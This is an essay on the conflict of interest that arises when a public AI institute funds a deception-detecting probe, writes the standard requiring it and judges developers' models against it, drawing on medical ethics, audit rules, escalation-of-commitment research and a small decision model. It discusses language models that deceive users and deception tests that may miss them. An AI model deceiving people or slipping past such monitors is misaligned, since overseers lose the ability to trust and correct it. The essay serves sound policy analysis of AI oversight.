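# Conflicts of interest when one body funds AI safety research, sets the standards and judges compliance

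## The three roles and the conflict between them

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems safe and how to tell whether they are. Governments have begun to fund this research, and some of the public bodies that distribute the money also test AI models or help write the rules for them. This raises a problem familiar from older fields of regulation, because a body that has paid for a safety method may later have to decide whether developers should use it and whether a particular developer has used it well enough.

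Each of those steps belongs to a different role. A *sponsor* chooses and pays for research on safety techniques, meaning methods for making an AI system safer or for testing whether it is safe. A *standard-setter* writes the requirements or guidance, legally binding or not, used to judge developers. An *assessor* decides whether a developer or model meets the standard.

Some AI institutes already hold more than one of these roles. The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology ministry, evaluates models before release. It also helps pay for a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects in its first round. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. A draft US bill would put research, standards and licensing in one centre.

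### A deception test

Suppose a public institute holds all three roles. It gives a university team a grant to build a test for deception in language models. The team trains a *probe*, a small classifier that takes in the numbers a model computes internally while answering a question and scores how likely the model is to be stating something it takes to be false. The probe does well in the team's trials. The institute then writes a standard that requires every developer to run the test on each new model and keep the share of suspicious answers below a limit. When a developer submits a model, the institute's staff decide whether it passes. Nobody involved has taken money from a developer or broken a rule.

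The institute is imaginary, but researchers have built similar tests. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes that could tell one model's lie about a hidden goal from another model's truthful denial of the same goal. Other results are much less encouraging. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier probes that scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but reports an average of 0.376 across four models when its own probes had to work outside their home domain. Part of the explanation is that if researchers fit a probe only on tasks where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the probe may have learned to track either one. On a yes-or-no task that prescribes a false answer, the two differ, and a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will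 get the truth wrong more than half the time.

It is also hard to know which results to believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that validating a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks such examples. A model told to play a deceitful character may only be role-playing. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what the model believes. A habit picked up in training can look like a plan to mislead. Whoever writes the standard has to decide what counts as deception, which examples the test must get right, and where to set the limit. Competent people could make different choices, and that discretion is the problem for the institute.

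### What makes it a conflict of interest

A widely used definition comes from medicine. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies, 2009), by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, describes a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In the example, the primary interest is the public's interest in a correct answer about whether a model deceives people, and the secondary interest is the institute's stake in the success of the test it paid for.

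Because the committee defines a conflict of interest as a risk, one exists whether or not the secondary interest ever sways anyone. Saying that the institute has a conflict therefore describes its position and accuses nobody. People in such positions often reply that outsiders should look at their motives or the quality of their decisions. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that an institution's are even harder to discern than a person's. It also said that many of the people affected by the decisions cannot judge them, and that those who can may only manage it after the damage is done. For example, if the deception test passes a deceptive model, the error may be discovered only when the model is in use. The committee added that many professional decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, and that people may not accept even a sound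 decision if they have grounds to doubt the decision-maker.

Money is the secondary interest that most policies address. The committee explains that people can count money, which makes it easier to regulate fairly than ambition or friendship. This does not mean that money corrupts more. The committee's list of secondary interests also includes professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends, students and colleagues, and the institute's interests are mostly of these kinds. Its reputation is tied to the test, which it has announced as an achievement. Its budget depends partly on having results to show ministers, and a test that every developer must run is an impressive result. Its staff may feel loyal to the university team they funded, with whom they have worked for years and whose next grant may depend on the test's adoption. Past public commitments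 also matter, because if the director has told a parliamentary committee that the probe works, it will be awkward to report a later discovery that it does not.

None of these interests is disreputable. A good research funder cares whether its projects succeed. The committee treated most secondary interests as legitimate within limits, and objected only when they outweighed the primary interest in a decision.

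This account has a gap when applied to public bodies. In the National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, the same committee defined the problem by the financial interests of the institution or its senior officials. An institute with no shares, patents or corporate gifts would fall outside that narrower definition, although it fits the general one. The committee also found no systematic research on institutional conflicts of any kind, so nobody could say in 2009 how often they distort decisions, even in medicine, where researchers have studied individual conflicts closely.

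Some scholars think it is right to leave non-financial interests out. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that if every belief, career ambition and school of thought counts as a conflict, the term no longer distinguishes anything and attention shifts away from commercial money, for which the evidence of bias is strong. They also worry about who gets excluded, citing an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees in which each recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had to stand aside for supporting a product. *Understanding "interests"* (2025), by contrast, traces the idea of an interest through Adam Smith, Bentham and Weber, finds that none of them confined it to money, and concludes that definitions should explicitly cover non-financial interests.

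The institute's case does not depend on who wins that argument, because Bero and Grundy do not limit conflicts of interest to money. They offer three rules of thumb: a conflict of interest can in theory be eliminated, unlike a person's training; it pushes judgement in a consistent direction; and its influence can reach well beyond one person. A staff scientist's conviction that probes are a promising line of research fails the first rule and probably the second, since scientists build careers on both sides of such questions. The institute's stake in this particular probe meets all three. The government could remove it by moving the grants or the assessments elsewhere, it pushes judgement towards the probe, and it affects every developer that the standard covers. So an assessor whose employer paid for the probe has a conflict of interest, while one who only believes in probes has an interest.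 However, the studies that Bero and Grundy rely on for sponsorship bias concern drug, tobacco, food and chemical companies. They show that sponsors with products to sell get favourable findings, and applying this to a public sponsor with nothing to sell requires a further argument.

### Self-review

When the institute examines its own test, it faces what auditors call a *self-review* threat. The international code of ethics for accountants, from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), defines this as the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, whether their own or that of someone else in the same firm, when the current task relies on it. The code's other four threats to sound judgement are self-interest, advocacy (promoting a client's position too far), familiarity (growing too sympathetic through long association)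 and intimidation (giving way to pressure).

Self-review can threaten independence even when the reviewer has nothing to gain. An accountant who valued a company's assets last year and now audits the accounts containing that valuation may not benefit from a favourable finding, but has already answered the question under review. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, covers this threat in its *Independence* standards for government auditors, giving the example of an audit organisation that designs a management system and then reports on how well it works. The standards treat all of an audit organisation's offices as one for this purpose, so the threat remains even if a different department designed the system. The GAO accepts safeguards, such as having another organisation redo part of the work, but the auditor must first acknowledge the threat.

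The deception test fits IESBA's definition of self-review closely but not perfectly. The university team trained the probe, but the institute judged that this approach deserved money ahead of others, and the definition covers earlier judgements as well as earlier work. In public research funding, it makes sense to use "self-review" for judging work that one produced, chose or paid for, though these are different degrees of involvement. If the institute gave the university a block grant and the university picked the project, the institute has little of its own to defend. If the institute's staff chose the probe over four competing proposals and helped to design the trials, its position is much closer to that of the accountant in the valuation example.

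Self-review also occurs at two points. The first is when the institute drafts the standard and asks whether its own probe is good enough to impose on everyone. The second is less obvious, because it comes when the institute judges a particular model, which is a developer's work. If the developer says that the probe has raised a false alarm, or offers a rival test that clears the model, the institute has to rule again on whether the probe is reliable.

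### Neighbouring problems

The institute's conflict of interest differs from *regulatory capture*, a common objection to regulators that are close to their subject. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for capture: a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence brought it about. They state that a policy failure without corporate involvement is not capture. The institute could write a bad standard without any company lobbying for it, and companies might well be the ones harmed, as when a developer with a better test of its own has to run the official one anyway. A conflict of interest can also exist without ever leading to a bad outcome, whereas capture requires one. The distinction matters because some defences against capture make the institute's problem worse. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical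 expertise inside government and non-industry funding for the field. Both proposals are reasonable, but they would leave public bodies with more techniques of their own to feel attached to.

A *promotional mandate*, a legal duty to help an industry or technology grow, creates a different problem. If a statute requires an agency to make AI safe and also to make the national AI industry flourish, the agency has two duties and no instruction about which comes first. The National Academies committee called this a conflict of obligation, and distinguished it from a conflict of interest because each duty has a plausible claim to be primary. A law may well require the institute to fund safety research, but a grant that ends in a clear negative result fulfils that duty just as well as one that succeeds, so the wish to see the probe adopted remains a secondary interest. The institute would face a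 conflict of obligation if the law required it to make the probe succeed.

Assessors that developers choose and pay have a different conflict of interest. Several recent proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that government licenses or designates to check AI developers or systems against set criteria. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, objects that a developer would typically select and pay its own IVO, which gives the IVO a financial reason to be lenient, for fear of losing a client. The institute has no clients to lose, but it is biased towards a technique, which can make it lenient with a developer that uses the technique and harsh with one that does not.

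Remedies for the payment problem therefore do little to prevent self-review. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies fund their evaluations without choosing the evaluator, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would bar auditors from any direct financial stake in the companies they assess. A public institute on a government budget satisfies both rules but still has to assess its own test. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends restricting non-audit services, which is closer to the problem. So is a point from an expert workshop, reported by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, that an organisation should not provide services to model developers and later audit them. But both concern help given to the developer under audit, whereas the institute helped a university,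 whose work is connected to the developer only once the standard makes that work compulsory.

### Four harder cases

Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The National Academies committee proposed judging the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. It proposed judging the possible harm by the importance of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the decision-maker is to someone independent. These factors help in assessing the conflict when the facts of the example change.

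Suppose the institute funds only basic science, such as work on how language models represent true and false statements, and someone else turns the findings into a test. The conflict is then weak. A basic finding can count against probes as easily as for them, so the institute's stake doesn't consistently favor one result, and by Bero and Grundy's second rule it is an ordinary scientific interest. But the boundary between basic science and its applications is weak. If the institute's best-known discovery is that models carry an internal signal of truthfulness, a standard based on reading that signal will make the institute look good whether or not its grants paid for the software. Governments also fund more than basic science. In *Our priority research areas*, the British fund asks for projects that develop mitigations for the risks of misaligned AI, which are safety techniques.

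**Another body writes the standard.** The institute has no vote on whether the standard includes the probe, which removes the plainest instance of self-review. How much self-review remains depends on how much the standard leaves open. If it fixes the test procedure and the limit, the institute has little room to favour anything when it assesses a model. If it requires only "an adequate test for deception", the institute decides what is adequate and so keeps most of its discretion. Funding can also link legally separate bodies. The National Academies committee recounts how the drug company Amgen was the founding and main sponsor of a project in which the National Kidney Foundation issued treatment guidelines. The guidelines recommended a higher target level of haemoglobin for patients with chronic kidney disease, which called for larger doses of Amgen's drug epoetin. Amgen had a product to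 sell and the institute does not, but it is still worth checking who funds the standard-setter before treating it as a separate judge. If the institute also gives up assessment, it has only an interest and an opinion, like any laboratory that would like its method adopted.

**The standard is voluntary, but buyers or courts treat it as binding.** Medical practice guidelines are usually advice, yet the National Academies committee used them as its example of a decision with wide consequences, because guidelines that set standards of care and criteria for insurance coverage can affect millions of patients. AI rules are moving the same way. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which certification by an approved IVO would help a company in court without fully shielding it, and California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded developers from tort liability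 if they met a private body's standards. If hospitals will buy only models that pass the institute's deception test, or if a judge treats a missing certificate as a sign of carelessness, a developer cannot sensibly refuse the test. The conflict is then about as serious as under a binding rule. It may be worse, because voluntary guidance is often not subject to the public consultation and judicial review that apply to regulations, and weak accountability makes a conflict more severe.

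**The institute funds rival techniques equally.** Suppose it gave the same sum to the probe, to a method that questions the model repeatedly and looks for contradictions, and to a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. This removes much of the bias from the choice among the three, because the institute can announce a success whichever one wins. It may still favor one of them, perhaps because its director has praised only the probe in public or its staff know one team much better than the others. It also has a stake in the three as a group. A developer may propose a fourth method that the institute declined to fund, or outside critics may argue that no existing test for deception is reliable enough to put in a standard. Smith and colleagues give some reason to think such critics could be right, and an institute that has paid for three of these tests is badly placed to rule on the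 question.

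## How paying for a technique could bias the standard and the verdict

The argument that combined roles distort judgement has four premises:

1. Paying for a technique gives the payer a stake in it.
2. Writing a standard and assessing a model both leave room for discretion, so a stake can change the outcome.
3. Researchers who depend on the body's grants hesitate to criticise it, and its research agenda decides which rival techniques exist.
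4. Nobody outside the body corrects the resulting error.

Serious damage requires all four conditions. If the evidence about a deception test leaves no doubt, even an institute with a large stake in the test has no room for bias in judging it. If outside critics can get a bad standard withdrawn within months, bias does little harm. The evidence for these effects is very uneven. Psychologists have studied people's attachment to their own past choices for fifty years, mostly with students as subjects, whereas the claim that grantees keep quiet rests largely on reasoning about incentives.

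### Attachment to one's own choice

Psychologists call persistence with a failing project *escalation of commitment*, and much of the research builds on a single experiment. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, had business students play an executive in a company whose earnings were falling. They read ten years of sales and profit figures for two divisions and gave $10 million of research money to one of them. Half then learned that, over the next five years, the division they had funded did badly while the other recovered, and half learned the reverse. All of them then split another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked. Other students did the same exercise, except that someone else had made the first choice.

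*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money into their original division after bad news, compared with 46.0% after good news. The effect was weaker among students who had inherited the choice. If an institute's probe disappoints in a later trial, the institute faces a similar decision about whether to drop it, pay for more work on it or write it into the standard anyway.

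Armstrong and colleagues object that the students did not have enough information to make a sound decision. One could defend giving more to either division, since research often takes a long time to produce returns and a struggling division may need the money more. On this view, the experiment shows that bad news changes what people do, but not that they do the wrong thing. The objection is weaker against the comparison between students who made the first choice and students who inherited it, because both groups saw the same figures and the right split could not depend on who had made that choice.

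More seriously, other researchers have often failed to get the same result. Armstrong and colleagues repeated Staw's case with advertising or product design instead of research spending. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, those given bad news put an average of 54.1% of the money back into their original choice, compared with 55.2% for those given good news. In five of the seven, the difference was in the opposite direction to Staw's. All the students had made the first choice themselves, so the design tests whether bad news leads people to invest more, but not whether responsibility does.

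Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested the effect of responsibility using Staw's own scenario in Polish. Their 365 participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. However, Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice, and Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought it made the result harder to interpret. A public funder always writes such a justification, in the award notice and again in the annual report. If writing a justification commits people to a choice, the failed replication is weaker evidence about institutes than it seems, but nobody has shown that the missing step explains why the results differed.

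Other retests fall in between. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used methods from experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose analysis plan was published in advance, reports partial support for Staw.

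Pooled results look better for the theory. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 98 estimates of the *sunk-cost effect*, the tendency to let money already spent influence a decision that it should not affect, and found clear evidence that it exists. They also separated two kinds of decision that an institute would face at different times. A *progress decision* is whether to put more money into an unfinished project, as when the university team asks for a second grant. A *utilisation decision* is which of two available things to use when one is already paid for. In a well-known example, people imagined having bought two ski trips for the same weekend, and many chose the more expensive one although they were told they would enjoy the cheaper one more. Choosing between a finished probe and a rival's test is closer to a utilisation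 decision.

Roth and colleagues found that the effect on utilisation decisions fades with time, so an institute that writes its standard five years after the grant may be less attached to the technique than one that writes it the next spring. They did not find that familiarity with economic decisions protects people from the effect. However, some of the more realistic studies they review found no effect. When researchers sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices, people who had paid more did not use it more.

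Another meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), examined what makes escalation more or less likely. Researchers have proposed many causes. People may want to justify themselves, or they may take more risks once they see themselves as losing. They may also have chosen the option because they liked it from the start. In that case the bias comes from the preference rather than the payment, and an institute's staff might favour probes just as strongly if a foreign government had paid for them.

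### Fair collection, biased reading

The most useful experiments for judging an institute test where in the process bias enters. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) told 164 students that a division was doing badly and offered them eight expert reports, four for further investment and four against. Each student picked four, rated them for credibility, relevance and the author's competence, and then decided how much of €20 million to reinvest. Students who had made the original investment decision reinvested €11.48 million on average, and the others €8.66 million.

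Both groups asked for roughly as many critical reports as favourable ones, but they rated the reports differently. Compared with ratings from 20 people who had no decision to make, the responsible students' ratings leaned towards continuing by an average of 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the others' did not lean at all. This leaning accounted for part of the extra money. Schultze and colleagues found it again in a further experiment, in which 204 students had no choice of reports.

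Schultze and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because people want to look fair, which is easy when choosing what to read because they can count the reports on each side. It is much harder for them to notice that they are finding more faults in the unwelcome reports. If institutes behave like these students, an institute could commission hostile reviews of its probe, publish them alongside the favorable ones, and still give the favorable ones too much weight, while the public file looked balanced. The bias was small, though, and the students had no career at stake.

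Psychotherapy research comes closer to the institute's task, because its experts test techniques they believe in. *Researcher allegiance* is a researcher's belief that one therapy is better than another, often because the researcher developed it or trained in it. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky and colleagues, 1999) examined 29 studies comparing therapies and measured allegiance from the researchers' published writing, colleagues' ratings and the researchers' ratings of themselves. The combined measure correlated at 0.85 with which therapy did better, where 1 would be a perfect match. If allegiance caused all of that correlation, we could learn almost nothing about the therapies from the trials.

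Later work put the figure much lower. Munder and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in results. The correlation also varied with whether the reviewers themselves believed in allegiance bias, so research on the bias may be subject to it too. Nor does a correlation show which way the influence runs, since sensible researchers come to favour therapies that work. The evidence supports a moderate association between believing in a technique and reporting good results for it, but nobody has settled how much of that association is bias.

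### From individuals to agencies

All of this concerns individuals or small teams. An agency decides through committees, its staff change, and the official who signs the standard may never have met the one who signed the grant. This could weaken personal attachment to a funded technique, but the attachment could also persist, because budget lines and published promises outlast the people who made them.

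Banks offer one of the few tests on organisations, and they are a good match because they review their own lending decisions. After making a loan, a bank has to judge whether the borrower will repay, and set money aside or write the loan off if not. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. When senior managers left, their banks tended to set aside more for losses and write off more bad loans. Turnover among outside directors, who had not made the loans, showed no such link.

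A bank in trouble may both dismiss its managers and write off its loans, with neither causing the other. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by using Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age, regardless of how the bank was doing. New chief executives still set more aside for future bad loans and cut lending. The analysis also rules out politically motivated lending and "ever-greening", in which a bank props up a bad borrower with fresh loans, as explanations.

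That is much better evidence that who is in charge affects how an organisation judges its past decisions. It does not show that the old chief executive was the biased one, because a new one has reasons to be pessimistic. Losses announced in the first year are blamed on the predecessor and make later years look good. Either way, the chief executive's personal stake seems to affect the judgement, which gives some support to the premise.

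If attachment to a technique leaves with the people who chose to fund it, then a new director, or an assessment team that joined after the grant, will be less biased, and ordinary staff turnover will give a public institute some of the benefit of formally separating funding from assessment. But a bad loan eventually stops being repaid, which forces everyone to reconsider it, whereas a deception test that misses deceptive models may go on producing reassuring results for years.

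The US Census Bureau is the nearest case of a public agency that built a technical method and then had to judge it. By law, the Bureau must keep people's census answers confidential while publishing detailed tables about every neighbourhood. For the 2010 census it used data swapping, which exchanges some records between places so that nobody can be sure whom a figure describes. In 2017 it announced that the 2020 census would use *differential privacy*, a method that adds calibrated random noise to statistics and mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single person. No ready-made version existed for a national census, so the Bureau developed, tested and deployed its own (*Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy*, 2018).

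Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) argue in *Escalation of Commitment* that this went wrong just as Staw's theory predicts. They say the Bureau exaggerated the danger in the 2010 tables because it used unreliable procedures to measure it, and that trial versions of the new data were poor. In their account, the Bureau had by then committed itself and could only press on, so the 2020 tables offered "neither privacy nor accuracy".

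The case shows that an agency can choose a technique, build it, and judge whether it is good enough, all without changing course under heavy criticism. It is weaker evidence of escalation, because a Bureau that sincerely believed data swapping was unsafe would also have pressed on, and rightly so if that belief was correct. Ruggles directs IPUMS, which supplies census data to researchers who want accurate tables and have to work with the added noise, so both sides of the dispute have something to defend. Unlike the institute, the Bureau was applying the method to its own publications and was not judging a private company.

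### Room for discretion

A stake can only change a decision that requires judgement, and research on escalation supports this. Schultze and colleagues note that in the typical case a project falls short of expectations without clearly failing, and that people escalate less when they receive unambiguous news of failure. They also cite studies in which people who had picked a job applicant later rated that person's poor performance more favourably than people who had not. The participants were judging quality, as an assessor does, and no further money was involved.

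Deception tests are full of the ambiguity that Smith and colleagues described, and even a standard that looks precise leaves much to the judgment of the staff who apply it. Suppose the imaginary institute allows at most 2% of a model's answers to be suspicious, and the probe flags 24 out of 1,000, so the model fails. The developer points out that the model was writing dialogue for a villain in six of the flagged answers. The staff agree to exclude those six, which leaves 18, and the model passes.

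The staff may well be right about the villain, but their view of the probe has influenced their ruling. On paper, they could justify either keeping or removing the six answers. If they trust the probe, they may suspect that the role-play defence is an excuse and keep the answers in. If they are anxious to show that the test produces few false alarms, they may be glad to take the answers out.

A standard that fixed the questions, the scoring and the treatment of role-play in advance would leave the assessors little to decide, and is probably worth writing where the science allows. But if the sponsor drafts the standard, the people who paid for the probe choose those questions and scoring rules. Even if they act honestly, they will probably take examples from the probe's own trials because those are the ones they know, and the probe does well on them.

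A *performance-based standard*, which states the required result and leaves the choice of technique open, has a similar weakness. It might require developers to show that their model deceives users in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. Developers can choose any test to show this, but the assessor needs another measure to check whether that test really measures deception, and will be tempted to use its own.

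This premise seems sound for deception tests today, and unlike the claims about attachment, it doesn't depend on psychology. It will hold less well for techniques that are easier to check. If the institute had paid for a faster way to confirm that nobody has altered a model's files, it would be clear whether the method worked, so the institute's pride in it would have little room to bias the verdict.

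### Dependent critics and missing rivals

The people best able to criticise the institute's probe are other researchers who build or test probes. In a small field, many of them will have received money from the institute or hope to get some. Suppose the institute puts the draft standard out for comment while a researcher who thinks the probe is unreliable has a grant application under review there. Even if nobody threatens her, she might stay silent and tell herself that someone else will raise the point, or raise it so gently that it has no effect.

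It is hard to measure how often people keep criticism to themselves, because only published criticism can be counted. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides some evidence from biology and medicine. It examines what happened in fields where a leading scientist died early. Scientists who had not worked with the leader began to publish more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The researchers conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive. This evidence is indirect, because a leading scientist is not a public funder and the study concerns people who stayed out of a field rather than people who worked in it but withheld criticism.

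However, scientists also make their names by finding mistakes, and a funder that is seen to punish critics will lose good applicants. Grantees whose methods lost out to the probe have good reason to criticise it. Many people in AI, including Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, do not need a public institute's money. But a company that will have to pass the test has its own reasons for calling it unreliable, and an institute can dismiss the criticism on those grounds even when it is correct. The critics whose motives are hardest to question are academics without company money, who may need the institute's grants most. If they take the grants, it is unclear whether they can also serve as independent advisers on the standard, a question American courts have already faced over environmental grants.

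The other half of the premise, about the research agenda, is stronger and does not depend on anyone's courage. Suppose two methods of detecting deception, the probe and one that cross-examines the model, look equally promising. The institute funds trials of the probe, and nobody funds trials of the other method. Three years later, only the probe has a record of successful tests. Even an impartial standard-setter that follows the evidence will then choose the probe, because the original grant decision left it with no evidence for anything else.

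Moving the assessors to a separate agency would not remove this bias, because it lies in the evidence they would use. The remedy has to change the funding, through several funders with different priorities or a policy of paying for trials of methods that the institute did not choose. Every research programme has to choose, and a field with a single public funder still has more techniques than a field with none, so the fair comparison is with what companies and charities would have funded otherwise. The institute's agenda matters little if they would have funded a rival method anyway, but it matters a great deal if the institute is the only sizeable funder of independent tests.

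### Correction from outside

Even a biased standard might not last if others could expose and replace it. The Census Bureau was unusually open with its critics. According to *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020), it published its algorithm and code, and repeatedly released measures of data quality as the design changed, partly in response to criticism. Muralidhar and Ruggles use the demonstration data in their attack.

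Yet the Bureau kept differential privacy. Its defenders would say that it listened and improved the method, while its critics would say that it still refused to give way on the main point. Openness let outsiders find faults but gave them no power to act on them. An AI institute may not be able to be as open. If it publishes the exact questions in its deception test, developers can train their models to pass them, so it has a legitimate reason to keep secret what a critic would most need to see.

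Developers are the outsiders with the most money and the strongest motive to correct the institute. A company that fails because of a false alarm will hire experts, publish a rebuttal and perhaps go to court. This is a serious objection to the premise, and it may well be enough to stop a test that is too strict. But a company whose deceptive model passes has no reason to complain, and may not even know that anything is wrong. The users it deceives are scattered and do not realise they are being deceived. Pressure from developers will therefore tend to correct the institute's false alarms but not its missed cases, and over time it could make the test more lenient than the institute's own attachment to the technique would have made it.

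Others could also correct a biased standard, such as a foreign institute that runs the same probe and gets worse results, a privately funded university team, or a parliamentary inquiry after an accident. Each would need expertise and access to models, and only the inquiry could force a change. Of the argument's premises, the one that no outsider will correct the standard depends most on the country. It is close to false where the law requires outside review before a standard takes effect, but largely holds where one institute has sole access to the models and makes the final decision.

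### A model of early adoption

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how a modest stake can do a lot of damage.

Suppose that a new safety technique has a probability of 0.5 of working. If the standard-setter adopts it and it works, the public gains 1 unit. If the standard-setter adopts it and it turns out to be worthless, the public loses 4, because developers release dangerous models in the belief that they are safe. Rejecting the technique yields 0. With a probability *p* that the technique works, adoption is worth

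*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than 0.8, so a neutral body adopts only if it is more than 80% confident.

Suppose a sponsor makes the decision, and loses 1 unit of its own, in embarrassment or budget, if it abandons the project it paid for. It compares 5*p* − 4 with −1 instead of 0, so it adopts the technique when *p* is greater than 0.6.

Both bodies learn from trials. A trial passes 70% of working techniques and 30% of worthless ones, each trial is independent of the last, and one failure ends the matter. After a single pass, the probability that the technique works is

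0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

That is enough for the sponsor to adopt the technique, but the neutral body orders a second trial. After two passes, the probability is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845, and the neutral body adopts it too.

| | Sponsor | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts above a probability of | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Passes needed | 1 | 2 |
| Working techniques adopted | 70% | 49% |
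| Worthless techniques adopted | 30% | 9% |
| Expected value to the public | −0.25 | +0.065 |

The last row is the expected gain minus the expected loss. For the sponsor it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 4 = −0.25, and for the neutral body it is 0.5 × 0.49 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.09 × 4 = +0.065. The sponsor's result is negative, so the public would be better off if the sponsor never adopted anything. Nobody in the model lies or misreads a trial. The sponsor's estimate of 0.70 is correct, but the sponsor acts on it too soon. The sponsor also approves more of the techniques that work than the neutral body does, so anyone who counts only its successes will think it is doing well.

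The sponsor's behavior changes in steps as its stake grows. A sponsor that stands to lose less than 0.5 behaves like the neutral body, because its threshold stays above 0.70 and it still waits for the second pass. Above 0.5 it adopts after one pass. Above 1.5 it would adopt without a trial, and above 2.5 it would adopt even after a failed trial, when the probability has dropped to 0.3. This gives some support to the view that small conflicts of interest are harmless, but it also means that a slightly larger one can matter a lot.

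The model's weak point is its assumption that each body stops testing once its threshold is crossed. If trials were free and quick, a sponsor that thought ahead would want a second. It expects to lose 0.5 by adopting at 0.70, but only about 0.29, including its own embarrassment, by testing again and dropping the technique if it fails. If both bodies had to run two trials, they would make identical decisions, since one pass and one failure bring the probability back to 0.5, which is too low for either to adopt. All the harm in the model therefore comes from stopping early. This could realistically happen when trials take months and a minister is waiting for an announcement. A rule that fixes the number of independent trials in advance would prevent it, but not the biased reading that Schultze and colleagues found, which the model leaves out.

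### Bias in the other direction

An institute that knows people suspect it of favouritism may treat a technique it funded more harshly than the technique deserves. It might require an extra trial of the probe that it would not require of a rival technique, or give the review to a panel of known sceptics. A new director whose predecessor championed the probe might drop it to show that things have changed, much as the new bank chiefs set aside more money to cover losses on their predecessors' loans.

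Direct evidence of this in public bodies is lacking, but some findings make it plausible. Schultze and colleagues expected their students to search fairly because people facing a loss want to appear unbiased. An institute with the same wish would be most likely to overdo its fairness where others can see it, such as in the number of trials or the choice of panel, and could still interpret the results favourably. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that having persisted with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having given up too early on a good one. Public embarrassment over one technique may therefore change how an institute judges the next.

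In the model, a harsh body loses something by adopting its own technique, for example 0.5 from accusations of favouritism. With that loss, it adopts the technique only if the probability that it works exceeds 0.9. Two passes are not enough to reach that threshold, so if there is time for only two trials it never adopts the technique, and the public gets 0 instead of the 0.065 it would get from a neutral body. If a third trial can be run without any loss, three passes raise the probability to about 0.93. Adopting only then is worth about 0.12 to the public, more than the neutral body achieved with two trials. The harsh body approves just 34% of working techniques, but fewer than 3% of worthless ones. When mistakes are this harmful, the public loses little from some excess caution, at least while delay does no harm and developers have another adequate test to use in the meantime.

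The possibility of harshness complicates the whole argument. One of Bero and Grundy's marks of a conflict of interest is that it pushes judgement in a consistent direction. If some institutes favour their own techniques and others are too hard on them, an outsider who knows only that the institute paid for the probe cannot tell which way to correct for it. A developer that fails the test cannot tell either, because the institute may trust its own probe too much or may be making a show of rigour. In both cases, the institute's history with the probe has affected a decision that should have depended on the model.

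## Why a body that judges safety needs research of its own

Taking the grants away from the imaginary institute would end its stake in the probe. But it might also leave the institute with assessors who can't tell a good deception test from a bad one and have to trust the developer's account of the results. People who defend combined roles consider that ignorance the greater danger, because a conflict of interest mostly affects close calls, while an assessor who doesn't understand the evidence can get easy ones wrong too.

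### Learning by doing research

The usual form of this argument comes from two economists, Cohen and Levinthal, who wrote about companies. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they assumed that firms do research partly to invent things and partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they used that term for an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows and is often a by-product of its own research.

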